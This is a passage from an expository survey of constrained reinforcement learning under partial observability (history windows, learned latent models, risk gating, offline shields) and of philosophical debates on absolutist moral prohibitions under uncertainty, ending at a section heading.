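An agent that doesn't know the transition and observation probabilities can't update a belief by Bayes' rule. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) instead let it keep a window of recent history, containing the last l + 1 observations and the l actions between them. They treat each possible window as a state of an ordinary MDP with an expected-cost limit. The agent always knows the current window, so it can use learning methods designed for visible states.

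The window discards everything older, which can be dangerous. Suppose the robot's camera reports "occupied" three times and then "clear". If nobody has moved, the probability that someone is there, given the full history, is 0.9. A robot that keeps only the last reading calculates a probability of 0.012, so it drives.

Zaccaria and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption called uniform filter stability. Take two agents with different histories, and let both perform the same action and receive the same observation. Their beliefs must then move closer together by at least a fixed factor:

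distance(b₁′, b₂′) ≤ (1 − κ) × distance(b₁, b₂)

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs' probabilities. The blind corner example violates the assumption. If one robot assigns probability 0.01 to someone being there and another assigns 0.1, a report of "occupied" raises these to 0.08 and 0.5, so the beliefs move further apart.

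Random transitions can fix this. Suppose the corridor is so busy that, at 85% of steps, the corner's occupancy is redrawn at random, again with probability 0.1 of being occupied. For a robot that keeps watching the corner, the assumption now holds with κ = 0.5. After the same four readings, the full history gives a probability of 0.025 that the corner is occupied, close to the 0.012 from the last reading alone. Strongly mixing transitions make old observations matter less, so a short memory loses little. However, they also make each reading outdated sooner. One step after a first reading of "clear", the probability that someone is there is back up to 0.087.

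### How large the error can be

The assumption leads to a bound on the error in a few steps. Two beliefs are never more than a distance of 1 apart, so after l shared actions and observations they differ by at most (1 − κ)^l. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected cost of the next step then differs by at most 2(1 − κ)^l between the window model and the real POMDP. The probabilities of the next observation also differ by at most 2(1 − κ)^l in total, and a wrong prediction there can affect all later costs, which add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest possible error in the discounted total cost, then

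Δ ≤ 2(1 − κ)^l + 2γ(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ e(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)²

The same bound applies to the total reward. For κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it is 200 × 0.5^l. The next table sets it beside the number of full-length windows for an agent with five possible observations and four actions:

| Window length l | Bound on the error in total cost | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
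| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The total cost can't exceed 10, so the bound for a window of length 4 carries no information. The bound becomes useful at length 10, but the method keeps a table with a separate entry for each action in each window, which would take more than a petabyte of memory. No computer could store the table for length 20.

The error matters more for safety than for reward, because a policy that meets the cost limit in the window model may break it in the real POMDP. The designer can compensate by tightening the real limit d to d − e(l), since every policy that meets the tighter limit in the window model also meets d in the real POMDP. With a limit of 0.692 and a window of length 10, the tightened limit is 0.497. With a window of length 4, it would be negative, and no policy could meet it. The tightened problem may have no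 solution unless some policy in the real POMDP has a cost more than 2e(l) below d.

### A price on cost

The learning algorithm puts a price λ on each unit of cost and alternates between two updates. This is called a primal-dual method. First it estimates Q(w, a), the expected total of reward minus λ times cost if the agent takes action a with window w and then follows its present policy. It shifts probability towards the better actions:

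new π(a | w) ∝ π(a | w) × exp(η₁ Q(w, a))

Then it adjusts the price, where V is the estimated total cost of the present policy and d_w is the limit in the window model:

new λ = λ + η₂ (V − d_w), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum

The price rises while the policy is too costly and falls otherwise. The constants η₁ and η₂ set the size of the steps.

The main theorem covers a fixed number K of rounds. Up to constant factors, the amount by which the average cost of the K policies exceeds the real limit d is at most

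max(0, d_w − d + e(l)) + e_est + √(log |A| / K)

where e_est is the error in the estimates of Q and V, and |A| is the number of actions. A tightened limit makes the first term zero. The last term halves when K quadruples. A similar bound, which gets worse as the slack shrinks, limits how far the average reward falls below the best achievable. Zaccaria and colleagues know of no earlier result that bounds both for a finite amount of learning in a constrained POMDP.

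The theorem limits the average cost of all the policies that the algorithm tries, so half of them could have zero cost and the other half twice the limit. Choosing one of the K policies at random for each run therefore limits the expected cost, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe. The agent also isn't safe while learning, because it starts with random actions and no penalty for cost, so at first it has no reason to avoid unsafe states.

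More data can't remove every error either, because with a fixed window, part of e_est comes from the truncated history. Reducing the rest of the error to ε takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many. This rate assumes that every policy along the way keeps trying all the actions often enough, which the algorithm doesn't ensure.

### The gridworld test

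Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a grid of seven by seven cells. The agent starts at the left edge and earns 1 for every step it spends at a goal on the right. Each step in an unsafe cell costs 1, and the discounted total must stay below 0.692. A move goes as intended with probability 0.7, and otherwise the agent takes one of the four moves at random. The agent can't see its position. It receives one of five signals ("safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal"), and one time in ten the signal is drawn at random. After 10,000 rounds, the averages were:

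| Window length | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer windows improved both reward and safety. With the longest window, the learner's reward came close to the 3.426 earned by a planner that was given the model and kept a full belief. But the learner's average cost was still about a third above the limit, which the planner met. An agent that could observe its position would earn 4.162 within the limit.

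In these runs the agent did not have to learn any probabilities, because the program computed Q and V exactly from the model. Zaccaria and colleagues did this to separate the effect of the window from estimation errors. They also did not tighten the limit, because they didn't know κ. κ is probably far below 0.5 here, since one move shifts the agent by at most one cell and hardly brings together two beliefs centred on opposite sides of the grid. In separate tests with a window of length 3, a tighter limit reduced both cost and reward. When the agent estimated Q and V from experience, its results were generally worse, even though it took 6,400 steps per round, or 64 million over 10,000 rounds.

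### Learning from camera images

A table of windows is useless to an agent that sees through a camera, because it hardly ever receives the same image twice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to compress past images and actions into a list of numbers called a latent state. The network learns to predict the next image, the reward and whether a violation will occur. A latent state that supports good predictions serves much the same purpose as a belief, but nobody has to specify the transition and observation probabilities.

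A second network, the safety critic, uses the latent state to predict an action's total future cost. The policy maximizes expected reward minus this prediction multiplied by a weight. Hogewind and colleagues first set the weight using the critic's predictions, as earlier work with visible states had done, but the predictions were so biased that the agent never learned a safe policy. They then used the costs that actually occurred in training, which worked.

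The tests used six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The agent stayed within the limit, an average cost of 25 per episode, in nearly every task. In one task with a four-legged robot, it went slightly over until the experimenters made the penalty weight adjust three times as fast. In another, the robot had to push a box that blocked its view, and it stayed safe but earned little reward. Training began with 60,000 steps of random actions, so the agent was not safe while learning.

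Later systems use the learned model to plan ahead. In *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), the agent simulates many action sequences before each step. If enough of them keep the predicted cost below the limit, the agent picks the ones with the highest reward from that group. Otherwise, it picks the ones with the lowest cost. *SafeDreamer* reports almost no violations, even when the agent sees only images. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds information available only in training, such as a robot's true position in a simulator. The critics and cost predictors receive this information but the policy doesn't, so the robot can work without it after training.

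On three of the navigation tasks, *PIGDreamer* ended with an average cost of 0.4 to 0.8 per 1,000-step episode, far below the limit of 25, and training took only 28% longer than for SafeDreamer. In the same tests, the 2022 method far exceeded the limit and failed completely on two tasks. But an average cost of 0.73 could still mean a violation in 73% of episodes. The averages also describe the agent after four million training steps, so they leave out the harm done during training.

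The paper's theoretical argument for the extra information is weaker than its experiments. It concludes that agents without this information underestimate risk, but it relies on an inequality that holds for the largest achievable total and is reversed for the lowest achievable cost. In the wide corridor, a robot that saw the state would have no risk, while one that chose a side blindly would hit someone with probability 0.05. A risk estimate that assumed a visible state would therefore be too low.

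All these systems depend on a model that predicts costs correctly in the situations the robot meets, and none has a bound on its prediction error. If the training images never include a person behind a glass door, the predicted cost of driving toward the door may be close to zero. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since applied the same approach to vision-language-action models, which are larger robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It uses a learned video model to anticipate violations.

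Sometimes the designer can't even specify a safety cost for each step. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, trained a network on stretches of behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. The network keeps a running summary of the past, which the policy receives along with the current state. A policy that saw only the current state could not fully comply with the constraint, because whether an action was safe depended on what had come before. In their experiments, the labelled examples came from an agent trained without any safety rule, so unsafe behaviour had to occur before the network could learn the constraint.

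A learned critic can also be too cautious. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) describes an earlier method that counted an action as unsafe if its estimated value was below the average for that state. Some action is nearly always below average, so the agent avoided harmless moves even when no danger was near, and it could get stuck before it found the goal. The paper's own method compares the current image with remembered images of unsafe states and checks the action only if they look alike.

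### Gating each action by its predicted risk

An agent may not need a full picture of the hidden state if the only question is whether an action will soon cause harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, trained a network to predict this risk, ρ, for each available action from a short window of recent history. Several critics also estimate the action's value. The agent combines the highest and the lowest of these estimates:

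Q_gate = (1 − ρ) Q_max + ρ Q_min

If the critics' estimates range from 4 to 10, an action with ρ = 0.05 scores 9.7 and one with ρ = 0.25 scores 8.5. The agent rejects any action whose risk exceeds a threshold and takes the best remaining action. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the least risky one.

One test was insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The controller sees a glucose reading every three minutes but not the meals, and insulin acts with a delay. It chose doses from the last 24 minutes of data, with a risk threshold of 0.25. After a month of training, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the next two weeks ten virtual patients spent in the healthy range and below it:

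| Controller | Adults: in range; too low | Adolescents: in range; too low |
|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0%; 4.2% | 71.6%; 11.2% |
| PID, a standard feedback controller | 80.4%; 9.7% | 66.6%; 20.3% |
| PPO, without a safety rule | 77.3%; 2.2% | 65.7%; 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0%; 1.9% | 66.3%; 13.3% |
| Belief-based POMDP planner | 74.4%; 11.6% | 56.9%; 10.0% |

Risk gating kept patients' blood sugar in range the longest and needed 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the planner. But adults spent more than twice as long with low blood sugar under risk gating as under Safe-PPO, and low blood sugar is a more immediate danger than high blood sugar. The differences in time in range between controllers are smaller than the variation between patients, which was 12 percentage points or more for most controllers.

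In two navigation tasks, risk gating earned more reward per unit of cost than any other method tested. In the first, its average cost was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, and its reward was 5.4, compared with 11.4. In the second, its cost was 106, compared with 278 for PPO, and its reward was 10.9, compared with 25.2. Both of risk gating's costs are still above the benchmark's usual limit of 25, so a good ratio of reward to cost does not show that an agent meets a limit.

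The method relies on danger showing up in the recent window and within the short period that the network predicts. The second condition fails in the wide corridor. Turning in causes no collision at the next step, so a one-step prediction rates the turn as safe, even though the robot then has to choose a side blindly. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance from an ideal safe controller depends on three errors: information missing from the window, a mismatch in how the two controllers penalize risk, and mistakes in the predicted risk. They don't calculate the first error for their tasks. In the glucose test, the predicted and measured risks were on the same side of the threshold 98% of the time. The measured risk was calculated by applying the controller's own risk formula to the next glucose reading, so the comparison couldn't reveal a fault in the formula.

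### Shields from recorded data

If the agent sees the state, it can estimate each transition's probability from how often it occurs and work out how far off the estimate may be. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses this method to build a shield from a fixed set of recorded runs, before the new policy acts.

For each transition, they put an interval around the estimated probability. If the data contain N uses of an action in a state, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

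√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

on either side, and the true probability lies outside with probability at most δ_T. To cover the whole model with confidence 1 − δ, they divide δ by the number of transitions and use the result as δ_T. The result is an interval MDP, a model with a range for each probability. The shield assumes the worst values in every range. It permits an action only if, even then, the agent could still reach its target and keep the risk of an unsafe state below a threshold θ.

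Suppose the only unknown is whether the delivery robot's wheels slip as it passes someone. There are two possible outcomes, and the designer wants 90% confidence, so δ_T is 0.05. If 1% of recorded passes ended in a slip, the shield has to assume:

| Recorded passes | Margin | Worst-case slip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.146 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

With a threshold of 5%, the shield permits driving past after about 1,150 recorded passes. Stricter limits need far more data. To certify a slip probability of 0.0005 with Hoeffding's inequality, the robot would need about 7.4 million passes without a slip. The inequality is very loose for rare events, and an exact calculation gives 95% confidence after about 6,000 such passes. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods can give tighter intervals.

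The guarantee involves two probabilities, δ and θ. With confidence 1 − δ, the data are representative enough that every permitted action is safe to within θ, which means only that the agent could keep its future risk below θ by acting as safely as possible from then on. If the data are not representative enough, the shield may permit actions with a much higher risk. Like the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues, this shield does not count risks already taken, so even with perfect data the risk of a whole run can exceed θ, as at the three corners.

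Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two methods that improve on an existing policy using recorded data. One, SPIBB, keeps the old policy's choices wherever the data are sparse. This protects the agent only if the old policy was safe, so the researchers first removed the forbidden actions from it. They compared the methods with and without shields on four problems: randomly generated MDPs, a boat that earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, an icy lake with holes, and a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. They used a 90% confidence level and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

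The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run, whatever the amount of data. On the lake, with little data, shielded agents avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, while unshielded agents missed the goal and also risked falling in. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded agents did about equally well on the lake. Galesloot and colleagues judged safety from rewards and didn't count violations. A negative average reward shows that a policy sometimes reaches unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may reach them too.

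The designer must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If the designer omits a possible transition, the interval model gives it probability zero, and the stated confidence no longer applies. There may also be states where no action meets the threshold. The program then permits the least risky action and any others with similar risk, which is sensible in practice but falls outside the guarantee. Hidden states would undermine the method at its first step, because the agent couldn't tell which state each count belongs to.

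Learning from records keeps the new agent from experimenting on people, but an earlier policy had to produce those records. That policy chose actions at random half the time in three of the four problems and 95% of the time in the waterfall problem, where the boat went over the edge during data collection, before there was a shield to stop it.

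## Moral prohibitions when a violation is only probable

When no policy can keep an absolute rule, a designer can replace the rule with a limit on risk. That step is harder for absolutists, philosophers who believe that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Kant held that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person. Absolutism is the strictest form of deontology, the family of moral theories on which an act can be wrong even if it would lead to the best results. Absolutists usually state their prohibitions for people who know what they are doing. It is less clear what the prohibitions require of someone who knows only that an act may be of the forbidden kind.

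### The skier

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a bystander with a rifle shoots him dead. Suppose a moral theory permits killing someone who is attempting murder, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others without meaning to. The bystander can't tell what the skier intends, and assigns probability p to his being innocent.

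This uncertainty concerns a hidden fact, because the skier's intentions are already settled. In a version with a random outcome, the shooter knows that the skier is a murderer, but a climber is standing near the skier, and with probability p a gust of wind will carry the bullet into the climber. Ordinary life is full of random risks like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which might kill a pedestrian, and *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of driving to the shops for chocolate.

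The two versions differ in what the shooter can do about the risk. The shooter might be able to discern the skier's intentions with a good pair of binoculars, but has no way to find out what the next gust will be.

The two cases also differ under the doctrine of double effect, which many absolutists accept. It forbids intentional harm to innocent people but can permit harm that is a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end. If the wind carries the bullet into the climber, the death is a side effect, so an absolute ban on intentional killing doesn't cover it. When the hidden fact is whether the skier is innocent, the doctrine doesn't settle the case, because the shooter intends to hit him. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot pleads that his plan would have worked just as well if everyone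 there had been a soldier, so he never intended to harm the innocent. No defender of the doctrine would accept this excuse, but defenders must then decide how probable a target's innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

### Three options

Huemer's argument against absolute prohibitions runs as follows, for any forbidden kind of act K:

1. According to absolutism, it is wrong to do what one knows to be an act of kind K, however much good it would do.
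2. People often have to decide about acts that have some probability p, between 0 and 1, of being of kind K.
3. The prohibition must therefore rule out such an act whenever p is above 0, only when p is 1, or when p is above some threshold t in between.
4. If any probability above 0 is enough, almost every act is wrong.
5. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies.
6. If a threshold decides, two acts can each be permissible while doing both is wrong.
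7. None of these results is acceptable, so absolutism is false.

Promises illustrate the fourth premise, since almost anything a person does today might break a promise they made years ago and have forgotten. The fifth is clear from court cases. No court is ever completely certain of a defendant's guilt, so a ban that applied only when guilt or innocence was certain would not guide any real verdict.

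The sixth premise needs some arithmetic. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group of ten. Each is innocent with probability 4%, independently of the other. The shooter may kill either one. But the probability that at least one is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 0.0784

so killing both carries a 7.8% risk of a forbidden killing, which is above the threshold. At this threshold, the same conflict arises for any pair of equal, independent risks between about 2.5% and 5%.

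Huemer says that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". According to this principle, a person may perform two acts together if each is permissible regardless of whether they also perform the other. A bomb-disposal officer may cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets off the bomb. This is not a counterexample, because she may cut one wire only if she leaves the other alone. The skier case does meet the principle's condition, because shooting one skier has no effect on the other slope.

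If the theory judges each shot separately and ignores the total risk, it permits killing both skiers with two shots but forbids a skilled shooter from killing both with one bullet, because that single act carries a 7.8% risk.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is certain gives a reason of weight W against an act, then a violation with probability p gives a reason of weight p × W. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 1,000 people die. A 4% risk of such a killing then weighs as much as 40 deaths, so nobody may shoot a skier to save ten people. Shooting both skiers to save twenty is also forbidden, because the two risks together weigh as much as 80 deaths. These weights add up as expected numbers of violations do, so the verdicts on single acts and pairs no longer conflict. However, this theory permits killing a person known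 to be innocent to save 1,001 others, which an absolutist rejects.

### A separate limit for each victim

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) keep the threshold but apply it to each possible victim separately, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a patient-centred approach. Its appeal comes from the idea that prohibitions on killing protect individual people, each of whom can object to what others do to them. Each skier faces a 4% risk and nobody faces the combined 7.8%, so the shooter may kill both, with one bullet or two. The approach can also allow criminal courts, because a large court system that is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year need not impose more than a small risk on any one of them.

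The conflict comes back when two risks fall on the same person. Two independent 4% risks to one skier would again make 7.8%. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, and presses a different objection. A soldier in a just war has three ways to end it, all of which would save far more lives than they cost. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian. He can bomb a building that holds either 500 civilians or 500 soldiers. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a threshold of 10% per person, the results are:

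| Tactic | Expected number of innocent deaths | Highest risk to any innocent person or possible innocent | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 0.101 | 10.1% | No |
| Bomb the building | 50 | 10% | Yes |
| Destroy a random city | 1,000,000 | 10% | Yes |

A soldier who had to choose between the brother and the city would have to destroy the city.

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a case in which the risk to each person is smaller still. A driver learns that starting his car will release a virus that will spread around the world until it reaches and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far below any sensible threshold, yet driving to buy running shoes is clearly wrong. Nobody can name the victim beforehand, but the driver could have foreseen that there would be one and that this person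 would have a complaint.

A limit on each person's risk also gives agents a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the computer has drawn the city but not yet displayed its name. Until the soldier looks at the screen, each city has a 10% chance of being the target, so the limit permits him to launch. Once he looks, one city's risk is 100% and the limit forbids the launch. He therefore has the same reason to avoid the screen as the delivery robot had to leave its camera off. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, finds it extremely implausible that people may kill the innocent as long as they shield themselves from knowing who the victims are.

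### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Any threshold also needs a justification for being, say, 5% rather than 6%. Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose a stochastically dominated option, a principle that is hard to dispute, and derives a threshold from it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails and another pays $1 if it lands heads. The tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, because both are equally likely to pay at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

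In his main example, a man has tickets for a big game but vaguely remembers promising his friend Petunia that he would help paint her house that afternoon. Leaving the promise aside, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Since the duty to keep promises is absolute, Tarsney gives keeping a promise the value +∞ and breaking one the value −∞. If p is the probability that the man made the promise, his chances of reaching each level are:

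| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 1 | p | p |
| Go to the game | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

Painting dominates the game when p ≥ 1 − p, so he must paint if the promise is at least 50% likely. If his team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting, the chance of reaching 20 at the game drops to ⅔(1 − p) and the threshold falls to 40%. An ordinary expected-value calculation would give no useful answer, because any chance of −∞ outweighs every finite benefit.

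The derivation shows where a threshold comes from, but 50% is far too high for serious matters. It would let a judge punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney answers that dominance sets only a minimum, to which deontologists may add stricter principles. He admits that they will struggle to explain, without moving towards expected values, why killing should have a lower threshold than telling a white lie.

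The simple argument also requires that complying with a duty count as better than any ordinary benefit. If leaving an innocent skier alone were neutral, shooting would have some chance of a better result, and dominance would rule it out only if p were 1. Tarsney adds that if the agent is uncertain enough about the background value of all the options, this requirement no longer applies, and the threshold can fall close to zero.

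For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice by itself. He argues that deontology doesn't trade off violations in different choices, since a deontologist will not tell one lie to avoid having to tell five later. On this view, a pair of choices has no total risk to compare with the threshold. Someone who can shoot the skiers separately makes two choices, even if a single bullet carries out both. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, there is one choice, and at a 5% threshold its 7.8% risk makes it wrong. Whether the shooter may fire a bullet that hits both skiers therefore depends on whether they could have shot them separately, a result Tarsney calls extremely counterintuitive.

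### Ranking the right before the good

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks which absolutist theories can give a verdict on every act, permit some risks and forbid others, treat morally equivalent acts alike, and favour the less wrongful of two otherwise equally good acts. He proves that no theory can do all of this if it forbids acts for their own risks without comparing them with the alternatives. A fixed threshold fails for this reason. It also forbids every option when all of them are above the threshold, even if one is much less wrongful than the rest.

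Theories that compare the available acts can meet every requirement on the list. Under one such theory, the agent minimizes expected wrongdoing and considers benefits only to break ties. This doesn't forbid everything, because the least risky act is permissible even if every act carries some risk. But the agent would have to let the ten people die if shooting the skier carried a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent man and holding fire carried none.

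*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) also defends strict priorities with tools from decision theory. According to the Stanford article, it avoids the extreme result by having the agent neglect very small probabilities. That lets the shooter save the ten. However, two risks just below any cut-off can add up to one above it, so the problem of the two skiers may return on a smaller scale.

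Lazar and Lee-Stronach's *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* defends absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory by capping the value of benefits. Suppose that saving ten lives is worth 60, saving twenty is worth 84, and saving any number is worth less than 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No benefit can then justify a killing that is certain to be wrongful, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of nearly 10%. If shooting each skier carries a 4% risk of killing an innocent person, shooting the first has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. Shooting the second as well adds only 24 in benefits and another 40 in expected harm, so the shooter should stop after one.

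This doesn't break the Two Rights principle, because whether the second shot is permissible depends on whether the shooter fires the first. But it is hard to explain to the second group of ten why their lives count for less because ten strangers on another slope have been saved. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that this needs explaining, and argues that the value of doing good can depend on whether the person doing it respects others. If someone made society happy by torturing a child, that happiness would add little or nothing to the moral worth of what they did. This is a good reason to discount benefits that come from wrongdoing, but it gives less support for discounting one rescue because of another when each probably wrongs no one.

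### Different acts instead of different probabilities

Tenenbaum rejects what he calls the multiplicative model, in which whether a risky act is right depends on some value multiplied by a probability. Thresholds and expected values both assume this model. He thinks the calculation makes sense for people who want to bring about as much of something as possible. But the deontologists he defends hold that moral rules govern what people do, not how much value they produce. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that taking a 10% chance of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as telling one.

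On Tenenbaum's account, risk changes which act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act with different rules. For example, a theory might forbid killing, permit endangering a life only for a very significant good, and permit trivial risks for small goods. The boundaries are vague, and probability alone doesn't settle them. Tenenbaum gives the example of a shooter with such poor aim that a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a person he fires at from ten metres away. Firing at the person still endangers them in the relevant sense, while driving the passenger home does not.

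A person's knowledge also affects what they can do intentionally. A man who has forgotten what he promised his wife he would buy can't intentionally keep that promise. He ought to find out what it was, but if he can't, he has no duty to buy yogurt merely because he most likely promised yogurt. Similarly, a host who must not serve meat to a vegetarian has to ask whether the guest is one, and may stop asking once she has answered. The duty to look for hidden facts thus follows directly from the rule, without calculating what the information is worth, and the rule gives no one a reason to avoid looking.

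In the skier case, a rule of this kind permits the shot if the shooter knows that the skier is a murderer, and otherwise forbids it, even with ten lives at stake. The verdict then depends on whether someone with a 4% doubt can know this. Tenenbaum doesn't settle the question, but suggests that the answer can vary with the stakes. The owner of a gentle llama knows that it won't spit at a child if being spat on would merely upset her. If he learns that its saliva would leave her in agony for life, he may no longer know that it won't spit, although his evidence about the llama's behavior is the same. Critics can reply that the rule depended on his degree of confidence all along.

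Moral prohibitions are hardest to apply to repeated risks. Firing a six-chamber revolver with four bullets in it at someone has a 67% chance of killing them, if every bullet is fatal. Firing 220 guns at them, each with 200 chambers and one randomly placed bullet, carries the same risk and is just as wrong. But Tenenbaum doesn't think that a series is always equivalent to one act with the same total risk. Someone may occasionally take a dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a severe allergy, because the colleague would have an attack only if stuck in a lift with the dog. If the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and brings it every day, the risk on each trip is unchanged, but the daily trips together endanger the colleague. Tenenbaum accepts that every trip can be permissible and the whole series wrong. He considers the series a separate act with its own moral status, just as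 setting up a court system is a different act from holding a trial. He gives persuasive examples of this difference but no general test for when a series counts as a new act.

### A budget for risk

A defender of thresholds can also apply the limit to everything the agent does, just as a risk limit covers a robot's whole run. With a budget of 5%, the first shot at a skier uses up 4%, leaving about 1%, so the second shot is wrong. This removes the paradox because whether each shot is permissible now depends on whether the agent takes the other.

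Huemer objects that no large institution could stay within such a budget. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, or one in 20,000. The risk of punishing at least one innocent person passes the 5% threshold with the 1,026th conviction. After a million convictions, the courts will have punished 50 innocent people on average.

The budget also has to be assigned to someone. If all juries share one budget, each conviction raises the standard of proof for the next, until nobody can be convicted. If each jury has its own budget, a jury that has convicted nobody can convict at 95% certainty, while one that has already accepted a 4% risk in another trial needs 99%. Members of the same jury might even need different levels of certainty, depending on which trials they sat on before.

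Tarsney reaches the same difficulty from individual choices. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten others. Then a thousand people, acting independently, may each take such a risk for different victims and different groups of ten, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. It seems that one person may then take the same thousand risks over a lifetime. If so, they could arguably take them all at once by pressing a single button, even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die. If learning the victims' names makes no difference either, the person may kill ten known innocents to save 10,000, and absolutism is false. A lifetime risk budget would block the step from a thousand people to one, but Tarsney finds this implausible because one person could then be forbidden a risk that another may take, merely for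 having taken more risks earlier. He would rather reject the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

A budget therefore removes the conflict only after someone has chosen the agent and the period it covers, and those choices can matter more than the percentage. A person who used up a new 5% budget every year for 50 years would have a 92% chance of at least one violation, while a single 5% budget for all 50 years would allow a risk of about 0.1% a year. If a country with one 5% budget split into ten countries with a 5% budget each, the combined risk allowed to its former courts would rise from 5% to about 40%, even if they treated defendants the same way as before.

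The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a test for institutions that does not require a risk budget. He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian who also benefits from roads may therefore have to accept some danger from traffic, even though the system is certain to kill someone. Applying the test still requires a judgement about which people and risks belong to the same system.

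## Formal norms for agents that act on beliefs

Whether a robot complies with a norm such as "do not drive into an occupied corner" depends on whether the corner is occupied, but the robot can act only on its beliefs about that. Philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of "ought". An agent's objective obligation is to do what is best given the facts, whether or not it knows them, while its subjective obligation is to do what is best given its beliefs.

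The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between what an agent objectively and subjectively ought to do with an example from Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which. Objectively, she ought to give the cure, whichever it is. Subjectively, she ought to give drug A, although she knows that A is not the best drug.

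A subjective obligation is therefore not an obligation to do whatever is most likely to be objectively right, since giving drug A has no chance of being objectively right. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, relief is worth 90 and death is worth −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, below A's 90. If Jill gives probability q to B being the cure, B has an expected value of 200q − 100, which exceeds 90 only when q is above 0.95, so she should give A even if she is 94% sure that B is the cure.

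Some philosophers use a third standard, what is best given the agent's evidence. If Jill misread the literature and became convinced that B was safe, B would be best given her beliefs, but A would still be best given her evidence. A POMDP agent that updates a correct model by Bayes' rule believes what its evidence supports, so the belief and evidence standards coincide for that agent.

Objective and subjective obligations differ mainly when states are hidden. The robot with slipping wheels sees the state and knows the probabilities, so it has nothing left to find out before it acts. Its two obligations are therefore the same, unless the next slip is treated as already determined, as it is in Ng and Jordan's construction.

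### Norms over time

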